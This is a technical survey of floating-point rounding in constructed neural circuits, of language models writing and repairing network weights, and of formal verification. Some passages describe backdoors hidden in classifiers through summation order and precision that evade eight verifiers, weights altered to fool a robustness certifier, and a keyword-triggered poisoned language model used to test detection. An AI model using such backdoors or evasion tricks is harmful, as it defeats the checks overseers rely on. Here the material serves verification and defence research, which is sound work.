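A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits, and an exponent that shifts the binary point. Many language models run in bfloat16 (BF16), which has 8 significant binary digits. BF16 can represent every whole number up to 256, but only even numbers from 256 to 512 and only multiples of 4 from 512 to 1,024.

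The number 257 lies halfway between 256 and 258. The usual rule for ties picks the neighbor whose last significant digit is 0, which here is 256. In BF16, 256 + 1 is therefore 256, and a counter that goes up by 1 never gets past 256. Other formats have the same problem at larger numbers:

| Format | Significant binary digits | Every whole number exact up to |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 256 |
| FP16 | 11 | 2,048 |
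| TF32 | 11 | 2,048 |
| Float32 | 24 | 16,777,216 |
| Float64 | 53 | about $9\times10^{15}$ |

Constructed networks often have to decide whether a whole number $z$ has reached a threshold $\theta$. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, do this in BF16 with two ReLU units, a rule they take from the compiler QwenPU:

$$[z\ge\theta]=\mathrm{ReLU}(z-\theta+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z-\theta)$$

The left side stands for 1 if $z\ge\theta$ and 0 otherwise. Loom's range tests use the same pair of units, with $t=z-\theta$.

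The rule can fail in BF16 once an input exceeds 256. Suppose $z$ is 256 above the threshold. The first unit should output 257, but BF16 rounds this to 256. The second unit also outputs 256, so the result is 0 instead of 1. If $z$ is one larger, the first unit outputs 258, the second rounds 257 to 256, and the result is 2.

To prevent this, the designer has to limit the range of $z$. If $z$ lies between $\ell$ and $u$, the largest number in the rule is $u-\theta+1$. The designer can also test the opposite condition, $z<\theta$, by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta-z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta-z-1)$, where the largest number is $\theta-\ell$. The two maxima add up to $u-\ell+1$. Chawla and Dhiman keep $u-\ell$ at 511 or less, so the sum is at most 512. At least one maximum is therefore 256 or less, and the test it belongs to is always exact.

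They also split long sums into groups with at most 256 weights of 1 and 256 weights of −1. Because the inputs are 0 or 1, every partial sum stays between −256 and 256, whatever order the machine adds the terms in. The machine never has to round, so every order gives the same result.

### A margin for carries

Sah's circuits can't avoid rounding in this way, because normalization in the pretrained model multiplies every slot by an unknown factor. To recover a number, a circuit sums as many as 39 terms, and the result is only approximate.

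When the circuit multiplies two numbers, it finds the carry from a column by comparing the column's sum with 9.5, 19.5, 29.5 and so on, and counting how many of these it exceeds. For example, 30 exceeds three of them, so the carry is 3. Every whole number is at least 0.5 away from these thresholds, so the carry is correct as long as the error is below 0.5. Sah's bound on the error grows in proportion to the number. For 81, it depends on the arithmetic as follows:

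| Arithmetic | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| Float32 | 0.146 |
| Float32, with weights stored in BF16 | 0.239 |
| TF32, with sums in float32 | 0.303 |
| BF16, with sums in float32 | 1.43 |
| BF16, with sums in BF16 | 6.64 to 14.70 |

Nearly all of the 0.146 comes from a deliberate 0.35% adjustment that Sah made to every second unit for BF16, rather than from rounding. The bound stays below 0.5 for numbers up to 133 in TF32, but only up to 28 in BF16. Between 64 and 128, neighboring BF16 numbers are 0.5 apart, so the next number below 80 is 79.5, which is one of the thresholds.

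Sah tested the circuits on 1,200 problems with numbers of up to six digits, counting only the digits that the circuit produces. In BF16, the circuit in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 got every problem right, and the circuit in IBM's Granite 4.2 got all but ten right (99.17%). Both reached 100% when the circuit ran in float32 and the rest of the model stayed in BF16. The higher precision adds little overhead because the circuits have fewer than 0.06% as many nonzero weights as the models.

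Wrong answers can look plausible. In a version of the Granite circuit that outputs one digit at a time, Sah traced five wrong products to carries. For −348 × 29, the circuit returned −9,082 instead of −10,092. The other four answers were off by one in a single digit, such as 42,011 instead of 42,021. In float32, the circuit got all five right. Sah observed errors of between 0.12 and 0.50 in the column sums, below the bound of 1.43 but large enough to change a carry occasionally.

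The Qwen circuit made no such mistakes in 400 multiplications. Qwen reads numbers one digit at a time, and its circuit stores each digit as four bits, while a single Granite token can stand for a number up to 999. However, Qwen's perfect score in BF16 is only a test result.

Accuracy also depended on the hardware. With the same Granite weights in BF16, the circuit solved all 600 problems in another test on an Apple chip, but only 598 on an Nvidia A100. More demanding operations need more precision. Sah simulated a divider for six-digit numbers on 10,000 random pairs. It was correct on every pair in float32, 73.9% of them in TF32 and 56.1% in BF16.

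### Settings that break a circuit

When a circuit is off, it has to output exactly zero so that it doesn't affect ordinary text. Sah achieves this with the activation function SiLU, which computes $z/(1+e^{-z})$. If $z$ is −89 or lower, $e^{-z}$ overflows to infinity in float32, and dividing by infinity gives exactly zero. Some software computes SiLU with a different formula that reaches exact zero only at −104. The circuits use values around −307, so they work with both formulas.

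Settings that make a model faster or smaller can interfere with this mechanism or with the circuit's arithmetic:

| Setting | Effect on the circuit | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler flag `-ffast-math`, or flushing tiny numbers to zero | An inactive circuit may no longer output exactly zero | Turn it off |
| FP16 | Weights of about two million exceed the maximum of 65,504 and become infinite, and zero times infinity is undefined | Limit these weights to ±4,096, or run the circuit in BF16 or float32 |
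| Circuit weights stored as 8-bit integers | Errors of 37.4 | Keep the circuit in float32 |
| Circuit weights stored as 4-bit integers | Errors of 81.0 | Keep the circuit in float32 |

Quantization, which stores weights as small integers, rounds the circuit's smallest weights to zero. Quantizing only the language model's own weights avoids this problem. With those weights at 4 bits and the circuit in float32, the five difficult products were correct and Qwen still scored 100%. The circuits also worked with PyTorch's compiler and with FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention.

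Even PyTorch's default settings can change a network's decisions. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) had language models write the weights of game-playing networks. He compared 60 of these networks in exact float32 and with PyTorch's default, which uses TF32 for convolutions. The default changed the decisions of 11 networks, on 355 of 3,666 steps (9.7%). In another comparison, networks written this way solved 70% of the starting positions in exact float32 and 56% in TF32.

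Lehmann attributes the changed decisions to large weights and exact cancellations. For example, a network might subtract 2,048 from 2,049 and multiply the difference by a large weight. TF32 rounds 2,049 to 2,048, so the difference disappears. Repeating a layer many times can also make a network sensitive to the software that runs it. In one calculation that repeats a layer 128 times, a batched evaluator for ordinary processors produced scores off by up to 10.6.

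### Verified networks that fail

Rounding can also invalidate proofs about trained networks. Researchers most often verify robustness, which means that every input within a certain distance of a given input gets the same label. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents efficient ways to find inputs that contradict the results of two verifiers.

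Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether a cautious certifier leaves enough slack to absorb the rounding. The certifier is itself formally verified and computes with exact fractions. It approves an image only if the winning label's lead is larger than the most that lead could shrink when the image changes by up to the allowed distance. The certifier overestimates this shrinkage, which leaves some slack.

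For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, Murray found counterexamples to approved test images only at distances of about two millionths or less, and none at the usual distances. This is because the rounding errors in those networks happen to be tiny, but the certifier doesn't check that.

Murray then changed the weights of a digit classifier to make rounding errors larger. The change adds one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancels the effect in the output layer. Over the real numbers, this makes almost no difference. In float32, however, neighboring numbers around one million are 1/16 apart, so adding the million causes rounding errors that remain after it is canceled. Accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found a nearby image that the network labels differently. Similar changes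 to classifiers for clothing and for color photos led to at least 204 and 370 false approvals, respectively.

Murray's new certifier also bounds how far the floating-point outputs can be from the exact ones, for every input within the allowed distance. The winning label's lead has to cover that difference too. The certifier rejects every previously approved case for which Murray had found a counterexample. The proof assistant Rocq checked the certifier's theory but not its Python implementation. Sah's proof about carries works the same way.

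### The order of summation

Rounding error depends on the order in which the machine adds numbers. Evaluated from left to right in float32, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ gives 0, but $2^{24}-2^{24}+1$ gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses such sums to hide backdoors in a digit classifier. The weights of one neuron are set by hand so that its output depends on the precision or the order of summation, and this output determines whether the network works normally or gives wrong labels.

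One of these networks was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed one at a time. Szász and colleagues tried eight verifiers, including two from the CROWN family. All eight missed a backdoor that depends on precision and another that depends on the order of summation, although none of the tested setups triggered the second.

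Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds contain the machine's actual result if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order as the machine. If the order differs, the result can fall outside the bounds. Checking every possible order isn't practical for long sums, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

The order of addition can also matter without an attacker. Sah's Qwen circuit adds a number $q$ and its negative to some output scores. The two should cancel, but the machine may add other terms between them. If $q$ is $2^{24}$ and a hundred ones come between $q$ and $-q$, float32 returns 0 instead of 100, because adding 1 to $q$ rounds back to $q$. Sah therefore proves a bound that holds for every order of summation. The actual $q$ is about 0.07, so even the worst order changes a score by less than 0.0052.

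A change this small can still matter if two tokens have almost the same score. With the unmodified Granite model in BF16, processing eight problems at once instead of one changed the outcome on one of 60 math problems.

### What the specification has to fix

A specification for machine arithmetic has to state the number formats of the weights, multiplications and sums separately. In Sah's BF16 circuit, changing only the format of the sums raises the bound from 1.43 to at least 6.64. The specification also has to cover rounding, overflow and very small numbers. Murray's main theorems, for instance, assume rounding to the nearest number, with ties going to the even neighbor, and require a proof that no value overflows.

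The order of summation is harder to control because it can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. The specification can fix all of these, or the proof can cover every order. *TAO* (2025), which describes a protocol for checking neural network computations, also lists merged operations and scheduling changes as reasons the same network can give different results. The protocol accepts any result within a tolerance set for each operation, so it could accept a wrong carry if the tolerance is larger than a circuit's margin.

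Finally, the specification has to identify the *kernels*, the low-level routines that carry out each operation, or at least state what they must compute. George and colleagues, for example, have to assume that a graphics processor's kernels match their float32 model. These requirements can be quite detailed. Sah recommends running the circuit in float32 with a standard version of SiLU, adding each pair of cancelling outputs before anything else, and leaving the whole circuit unquantized.

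A design that never rounds needs fewer conditions. If every value and partial sum is a whole number in the format's exact range, all orders of summation give the same result. The specification then has to fix only the format and the input range, and the kernels only have to add and multiply correctly. The sums in Chawla and Dhiman's network meet this condition in BF16, so they would also be exact in FP16, TF32 and float32.

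## Networks written by language models and checked afterwards

A compiler needs a program in a formal language, but a frontier language model can write a network's weights from an ordinary description of a task or from a game's source code. Takehi and colleagues introduced the term *weight-space programming* for this in November 2026. The term also covers reading and repairing the weights of an existing network, as long as the language model reasons about them instead of running an optimizer.

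In the main writing experiment, GPT-6 Astra received the source code of a game from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games on a 10×10 grid, and the layout of a network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. Astra had to supply all 20,486 weights in a single reply. It could not run code, train the network or watch it play.

Each game got only one written network, as Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out, so a single lucky reply could have produced a high score. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute:

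| Game | Network trained for 500 million steps | Written network | Written networks in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 25 | 517 | 514, 550 and 307 |
| Asterix | 55 | 53 | 66 on average |
| Seaquest | 89 | 53 | 26 |

The trained networks come from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses gradient descent to increase the score. Takehi and colleagues probably tuned it poorly. Goworek and colleagues cite another study in which a tuned version reached about 679 points on Breakout, though that study may have scored the game differently. Beating 25 points is therefore a small achievement. It is more impressive that a language model wrote a network that plays well without ever seeing it play.

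Astra might have reproduced a Breakout network from its training data. To test this, Goworek and colleagues asked for networks for a mirrored and an upside-down version of the game. The new networks averaged 515 points on both versions, while the network for the normal game scored almost nothing on either.

### Programs in the form of weights

Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in the original Breakout network are nonzero, and only six of the 32 units in the first layer do anything. Two of them track which way the ball is moving, and the other four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. The network ignores the bricks. Its weights go up to 1,000, so the units in the second layer are always fully on or fully off. The largest weight in a network trained with PPO was below 9.

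Such a network is easy to turn back into a program. Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra each translated one into Python without running the network, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that Goworek and colleagues tried.

The same researchers also asked several models to write a strategy in Python instead of as network weights. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, but its networks scored about 31. Models could write good programs about one generation before they could write good networks. This suggests that a model first works out a program and then translates it into weights.

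If so, the method should do badly on tasks without a short program. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, without showing it any images. Astra's networks averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 82% for comparing each image with the average image of each digit and 97% for training a network of the same size. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 set all 5,994 weights of a digit classifier and found that the result resembled the hand-crafted methods used before deep learning.

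Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, compares writing weights to writing machine code by hand, which is impressive, but people normally write source code and compile it.

### A test on unpublished games

Lehmann compared written weights with programs more systematically, on 20 families of unpublished puzzle games. A player sees a 64×64 grid of colors and must work out, for example, a route through a maze or where to click. Each family has 6 to 12 levels and ten visual styles, which change the colors and shapes but not the rules.

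The language models received each game's source code, but no solver and no data for about half the levels, and had to produce something that could play those held-out levels. In one condition they set the 57,289 weights of a fixed network, which can store information from earlier steps and repeats one of its layers 128 times per move. In another they designed their own network, and in a third they wrote an ordinary Python program. Lehmann's rules for weights forbade training, fitting and searching. The models could revise their first attempt up to three times, using reports of failures on the levels they had been shown.

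| Language model | Fixed network | Own network | Python program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 56% | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 43% | 84% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 68% | 97% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 33% | 74% | 98% |

The percentages are the share of attempts on held-out levels that succeeded. Repeating the best fixed pattern of actions solves about 4%, so the written networks do play the games. An unfamiliar visual style lowered the success rate of Astra's fixed networks by only about one percentage point, because the networks find objects by their role in the picture and not by a particular color.

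Still, the programs were clearly better, and the gap grew as the games got harder. The fixed networks succeeded 89% of the time on easy games, but they never succeeded on the one very hard game. The fixed network was large enough for these games, since it reached 90% when Lehmann trained it on the held-out levels too. The hard part was expressing the strategy in the form this network allows.

When the models designed their own networks, the results resembled ordinary code. In these networks, 93% of the parameters are exactly zero, and 90% of the rest are small whole numbers or powers of two. The networks compute AND by multiplying two values, and they run loops a fixed number of times. Lehmann calls them programs in network form. NumPy programs under the same limits on loops and computation solved 91%, compared with 79% for the networks, although the programs could use a few more operations.

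The networks were also slower, taking between 5 and 24 milliseconds per move on a graphics processor, while the Python programs took 0.8 milliseconds. Training the networks further didn't help. For games like these, a user who has the rules is better off asking for the program than for a network.

### Reading and repairing weights

Language models can read weights to some extent, and if they could do so reliably, one model could check what another had written. Astra and Opus 5.5 correctly named the game for all four of Takehi and colleagues' trained networks, in three runs each, but their accuracy fell to chance when Goworek and colleagues shuffled the weights. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, got a much smaller model to do it, though that model was right in only 38% of Goworek and colleagues' 132 attempts.

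The task is easier than it looks, however, because each weight in the first layer belongs to a known cell of the grid and a labelled kind of object, such as "agent" or "obstacle". Goedecke turned these weights into a picture with three lines of Python, and the picture for Breakout shows the paddle as a row at the bottom. Goworek and colleagues therefore trained networks on new games. Astra found the nine holes of a Whac-A-Mole game, but not that the player hits a mole by standing still. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, similarly concludes that a model reading weights without tools relies on local arithmetic and prior expectations, and doesn't trace the computation through the network.

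This would not be enough for a safety check. In another test, Goworek and colleagues trained a small language model to write gibberish whenever it saw a certain keyword, and asked Astra to pick that model out of a pair. Astra was right in all ten runs when the poisoned examples were spread throughout training, and in seven of ten when they came at the end. Astra never found the keyword or described what the model would do.

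Astra repaired a network that controls a simulated car by changing 3.5% of its weights. The car never cleared an obstacle before the repair, but cleared it in all 1,024 test runs afterwards. Astra also raised the score of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on the mathematics test MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of the model's weights.

The second result got most of the attention and criticism. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that Takehi and colleagues present two different techniques as one. In the experiments on small networks, Astra worked from the raw numbers (or from zeros), but for Qwen it wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. After the repair, 33% of Qwen's answers got stuck until they reached the length limit, down from 93%, but the repair didn't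 teach Qwen any mathematics. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, found that a standard optimization method does the same job in minutes while changing an eighth as many weights.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) measured these abilities on 42 tasks. A task's score runs from 0 to 1 and falls if an edit damages the network's other abilities. The software blocks training and counts every run of the network, so an agent can't find an edit by unlimited trial and error.

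| Task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Write a network | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Read a network | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Repair a network | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Recognize an impossible repair | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Compress a network without data | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Agents did worst at repairing language models, where none came close to a fix found by gradient descent. The Claude models did about as well as guessing at recognizing impossible repairs, where the network had never learned the skill. GPT-6.1 Sol skipped four of the 13 repair tasks, and runs that the software flagged for possible cheating count as zero until somebody reviews them.

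### Model checking a written policy

A network written by a language model comes with no proof that it is correct. The model may explain what every unit is for, but the explanation can be wrong, and the weights may not match it. There are theorems about compilers but none about what a language model will write, so Lehmann gives no guarantee for the written networks and only measures how often they succeed.

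One can still prove properties of a particular network once it exists. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) does this for small networks that choose actions. The method requires a model of the environment as a *Markov decision process*, which lists all possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state after each action. A *policy* picks one action in each state. Once the policy is fixed, the only uncertainty left is which state follows each action, so one can calculate how likely the system is to meet a requirement.

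Suppose a robot on ice is one step from its goal. If it steps forward, it reaches the goal, stays where it is or slides into a hole, each with probability 1/3. If it always tries again after staying put, its probability $p$ of reaching the goal satisfies

$$p=\tfrac13\cdot 1+\tfrac13\cdot p+\tfrac13\cdot 0$$

so $p=1/2$. In a larger environment there is one such equation for every state:

$$p(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,p(s')$$

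Here $\pi(s)$ is the action the network chooses in state $s$. The value is 1 at the goal, and 0 wherever the requirement has already failed or the goal cannot be reached. The model checker Storm solves these equations numerically, so its answer has a small numerical error but no sampling error.

Gross states requirements in a temporal logic, which can express conditions on the whole course of events. In one environment, a taxi on a 5×5 grid has to complete two jobs. Its tank holds 10 units of fuel, so it must refuel at least twice. The strictest requirement is

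$$P_{\ge 1}\big(\neg(\text{passenger}\wedge\text{fuel}<4)\ \mathrm{U}\ \text{jobs done}=2\big)$$

The U stands for "until". With probability 1, the taxi must complete both jobs, and until then it must never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. A reward that subtracts points for low fuel would only discourage this, because a policy could accept the penalty in exchange for something else. (To allow for numerical error, Gross accepts 0.9999 in place of 1.)

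The language model receives the environment model and the requirement, and writes all the network's weights. It also lists between 5 and 20 states with the action the network should take in each, and the software runs the network on them to catch mistakes. The language model may then correct the network using a list of states where the network's actions differ from those of an optimal policy. Next, Storm computes the probability that the network meets the requirement. If the probability is too low, the language model receives it, along with the network's actions in up to 200 states and one simulated episode, and tries again. Storm can check up to five versions.

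Gross tried this with two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, on the taxi, a slippery frozen lake and a simple stock market. The only aim in these runs was to reach the goal. In all 18 runs, the first version of the policy to pass the initial checks reached the goal with the best possible probability, before any correction. On the frozen lake that probability is only 0.822, because no policy can prevent every slip.

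The last check matters because a correction that makes a network more accurate can also make it violate a requirement. In one run with the fuel requirement, the first network met the requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the listed states. The correction step raised this accuracy to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. Accuracy counts every state equally, including those the taxi never visits, but a single wrong move on its actual route can make the trip fail. After one round of feedback from Storm, the probability returned to 1. All six runs with this requirement ended with a policy that met it.

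This is an exhaustive check of the states the policy can reach. Unlike a proof about an adder alone, it also covers the network's effect on its surroundings, as far as the model describes them.

The check covers only the stated requirement. All six taxi networks written for two jobs passed it, but it did not cover what happens after the second job. When Gross checked the same networks on three jobs, the probability of completing the third was 1 for four of them and 0 for the other two.

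### What an exact model costs

Somebody has to write the environment model first, and the calculated probability is reliable only if that model is accurate. If the robot in the example actually reaches the goal with probability 1/6 and slides into the hole with probability 1/2, its chance of success is 1/4, not the 1/2 calculated from the model.

The model also has to be small. Gross's largest has 16,496 states. Astra also wrote a network for Go on a 9×9 board, which has $3^{81}$, or about $4\times10^{38}$, arrangements of stones and empty points. No computer could list even the legal ones, and the checker would need a model of the opponent too. Gross's method requires the policy to have no memory, but Lehmann's fixed network carries 64 numbers from one move to the next, and these would have to become part of the state.

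Having to write out the weights also limits this approach. In 40 of 95 replies, the two language models produced a network of the wrong shape, usually because of a miscount, such as 33 rows instead of 32. The software detects this error immediately, but it occurred even with layers of only 32 units.

### A tractor controller

A real vehicle has no finite list of states, so engineers have to check its controller differently. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, Oksanen (2026) had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable write and repair a 253-parameter network that steers a tractor along a path. Every 0.05 seconds, the network receives the path ahead, the wheel angle and its own recent commands, and outputs how fast to turn the wheels.

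The existing network was trained on a simulated tractor that responded to a command after 0.2 seconds. Oksanen's research tractor takes 0.45 seconds, and its wheels then move more slowly than the simulated tractor's. Such a delay can make a good controller unstable. Suppose a controller corrects each error by 1.5 times its size. If the correction acts at once, an error of 1 becomes −0.5, then 0.25, and shrinks toward zero. If it acts one step late, the controller keeps responding to an outdated error, and the tractor swings further and further from side to side.

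Without simulation, Fable's repairs succeeded only occasionally. With a budget of 25 simulated drives, both models repaired the network and also wrote a working controller starting from zeros. An evolution strategy, which tries random changes and keeps the best, found no working controller from zeros. Gradient descent was more accurate than the language models but used far more simulation.

Oksanen checked the models' reasoning by *linearizing* the system. Close to the path, one can replace the network's curved functions by their tangents. The steering command is then approximately a weighted sum of the tractor's distance from the path, its error in direction, its wheel angle and the recent commands. Combined with the equations of the tractor, this gives a matrix $A$ that turns the small errors at one time step into those at the next:

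$$x_{t+1}=A\,x_t$$

The vector $x$ has to include the commands still on their way to the wheels, and a delay of 0.45 seconds means nine time steps of commands. Small errors die out if every eigenvalue of $A$ has a magnitude below 1. The weights in that sum also show which control law the network follows, and they matched the laws the language models had stated.

All the controllers written by the language models steered the real tractor without human intervention. Their errors were of the same order as those of pure pursuit, a classic method that steers toward a point ahead on the path. The field trial tested the controllers but did not prove how they behave in general, and the linear analysis applies only to small errors. A proof for the whole range would also have to cover large errors, where the steering reaches its maximum rate of 15 degrees per second and the linear approximation no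 longer describes the tractor's motion.

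## What can be proved about trained networks

Storm would check a trained taxi network the same way as a constructed one, because the check depends only on which action the network takes in each state. On tasks with too many inputs to list, a proof has to use the network's structure. The designer of a constructed network knows that structure, but with a trained network someone first has to discover it, or restrict it before training.

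### Proving the accuracy of a small transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding how a trained network works reduces the computation needed to prove something about it. (Jason Gross, the lead author, is not the Gross who model-checked the taxi networks.) They trained 151 transformers, each from different random starting weights, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head and no feed-forward network.

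On average, these networks are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs, which leaves about 13,000 errors. No proof can show that a network with errors is always correct, but a proof can still establish a lower limit on its accuracy. Running every input gives the exact accuracy, but takes about $2^{47}$, or 140 trillion, arithmetic operations.

To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues worked out what the networks do. The attention score rises by about 1.24 each time the number increases by one, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller number. The head then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters, except that the last one supplies the query.

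Take the input 50, 7, 31, 20, for which the network should answer 50, and consider one particular wrong answer. Let $D_j$ be the lead this wrong answer would have over 50 if the head attended only to the number $j$, and let $w_j$ be the weight of $j$ before softmax divides by the total. If we leave the small effects of position aside, the actual lead is

$$\frac{w_{50}D_{50}+w_{7}D_{7}+w_{31}D_{31}+w_{20}D_{20}}{w_{50}+w_{7}+w_{31}+w_{20}}$$

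The denominator is always positive, so the network avoids the error if the numerator is negative. This numerator is the average of the numerators for two simpler inputs, (50, 7, 7, 20) and (50, 31, 31, 20). If both of those are negative, the network also avoids the error on the original input.

The proof therefore needs to check only inputs made of the largest number, the last number and one other. There are at most $64^3$ such combinations, and the proof needs only about 34 million operations because it reuses intermediate results. It guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average. The guarantee is lower than the true accuracy because the proof counts an input as wrong whenever it can't rule out an error.

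Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies in total. Some of the shorter ones bound different parts of the network separately:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
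| Use a standard approximation for the path around the attention head | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The averaging trick shows how knowledge of the network helps. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of $f(x,y)+g(y,z)$, but checking every combination of $x$, $y$ and $z$ takes too long. Minimizing $f$ and $g$ separately gives a valid lower bound, but the two minima may occur at different values of $y$, so the bound may be far too low. If $g$ barely depends on $z$, one can first add its average over $z$ to $f$, which leaves only a small remainder to minimize separately.

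According to the explanation, the attention score depends almost entirely on the number being attended to. Proofs of the same length could guarantee higher accuracy for networks whose score matrices fit this explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents such proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, and lists two later studies that use the method.

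With inputs of 20 numbers instead of four, there are about $10^{36}$ possible inputs, and running them all would take roughly $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The proof with simpler inputs takes less than two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy. Proofs can therefore cover domains too large to enumerate even when the network was trained rather than constructed.

Depth is a harder problem than input length. The attention scores come from a product of several trained matrices. The strongest component of this product is about 620 times as large as the next, so a proof loses little by keeping that component and bounding the rest. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would take even less computation, but the proof would then have to assume that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual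 error, which makes the accuracy bound useless.

A designer can avoid this by setting the unwanted weights to exactly zero or by rounding after each layer, but gradient descent leaves small numbers everywhere. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why these numbers don't add up to something harmful. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of typical errors, which would not be proofs. Their networks also lack normalization and feed-forward layers, although they announced an extension to one-layer transformers with ReLU units that do modular addition.

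### Circuits that a solver can check

A less ambitious approach is to prove something about only one circuit, which is what interpretability researchers call the part of a network that carries out a particular task. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) turns claims about circuits into statements that a solver can prove or refute. In the main task, the circuit has to close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that opened it.

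Somani checks four properties over a fixed list of inputs. The circuit must make the same choice as a short reference program, and changes to irrelevant text must not affect that choice. Removing any connection must change the answer to at least one input. Small disturbances of the last vector in the residual stream must not change the choice.

Only the last property covers infinitely many cases. Suppose the network has no normalization before the output, so that token $t$ gets the score $u_t\cdot r+b_t$, where $r$ is the final vector. If every entry of $r$ changes by at most $\epsilon$, the lead of the correct token $y$ over $t$ shrinks by at most $\epsilon\sum_i|u_{y,i}-u_{t,i}|$. The choice is therefore safe exactly when

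$$\text{lead of } y \text{ over } t \;>\; \epsilon\sum_i|u_{y,i}-u_{t,i}|$$

For a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and 128 inputs per task, the solver proved all four properties directly from the trained weights, for both the quotation mark task and a similar task with brackets.

This didn't work for a model the size of GPT-2. Somani looked for small circuits in the trained model and tested each on inputs not used in the search. One bracket circuit was right on 247 of 256 new inputs, and its successor on 255 of 256. The only bracket circuit that made no errors kept all 144 attention heads, so it hardly simplified the model. The last quotation circuit was wrong on one of 512 inputs.

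Somani concludes that "we must build the object we can verify". The model already used forms of attention and activation that are easier for a solver to handle, and further training had removed its normalization with almost no loss in language modeling performance. Somani then replaced two attention heads with short programs that choose positions based on the tokens and their order, and adjusted only those heads' weights. The final circuit has three connections, which lead from the embedding through the first feed-forward layer and one programmed head to the output scores. It met all four properties on 1,280 prompts, with $\epsilon=0.01$, and the check took 67 seconds.

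This proof is about a network that is partly trained and partly constructed. It covers only the choice between two tokens on the listed prompts, assuming exact arithmetic. The solver found an input outside the list on which the circuit fails.

A proof about the circuit also doesn't cover the rest of the model, including a second route to the answer that the original training created. With both programmed heads switched off, the full model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts by using this route. Somani's adjustment could not have created the route, since it changed only weights in those heads.

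Refuting an explanation is easier than proving one. In another experiment, Somani wrote a program to explain a quotation circuit from a different model. The program agreed with the circuit on every example in the data. The solver then checked the program against a small network that imitates the circuit, and returned the input `! " !`. The circuit outputs a single quotation mark for this input, but the program outputs a double one.

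### How large a network verifiers can handle

General-purpose verifiers work directly from a network's weights, using the bounds and case splits described earlier, so they don't require an explanation of the network. Their developers compare them every year in VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,618 problems, each with its own time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. α,β-CROWN won, and vibecheck, which its developers created with Claude Code in two months, came second.

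The networks in the competition vary widely in size:

| Network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Certificate for a stable controller | 275 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million |

These are the sizes of the networks in the competition's problems, so they don't show how many of those problems the tools could solve. Attention adds a difficulty besides size, because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. Somani reports that at GPT-2's width, such products made direct encodings of the circuits intractable. VGGNet16, which has no attention, is about 1,800 times as large as the largest vision transformer in the table.

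Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model by current standards, has about six times as many parameters as VGGNet16 and 10,000 times as many as these vision transformers. Verification also requires a property to prove, however fast the verifier is. For an image classifier, this property is typically robustness around one given image. Gross and colleagues instead prove a bound on accuracy over all inputs, but for a network with one layer.

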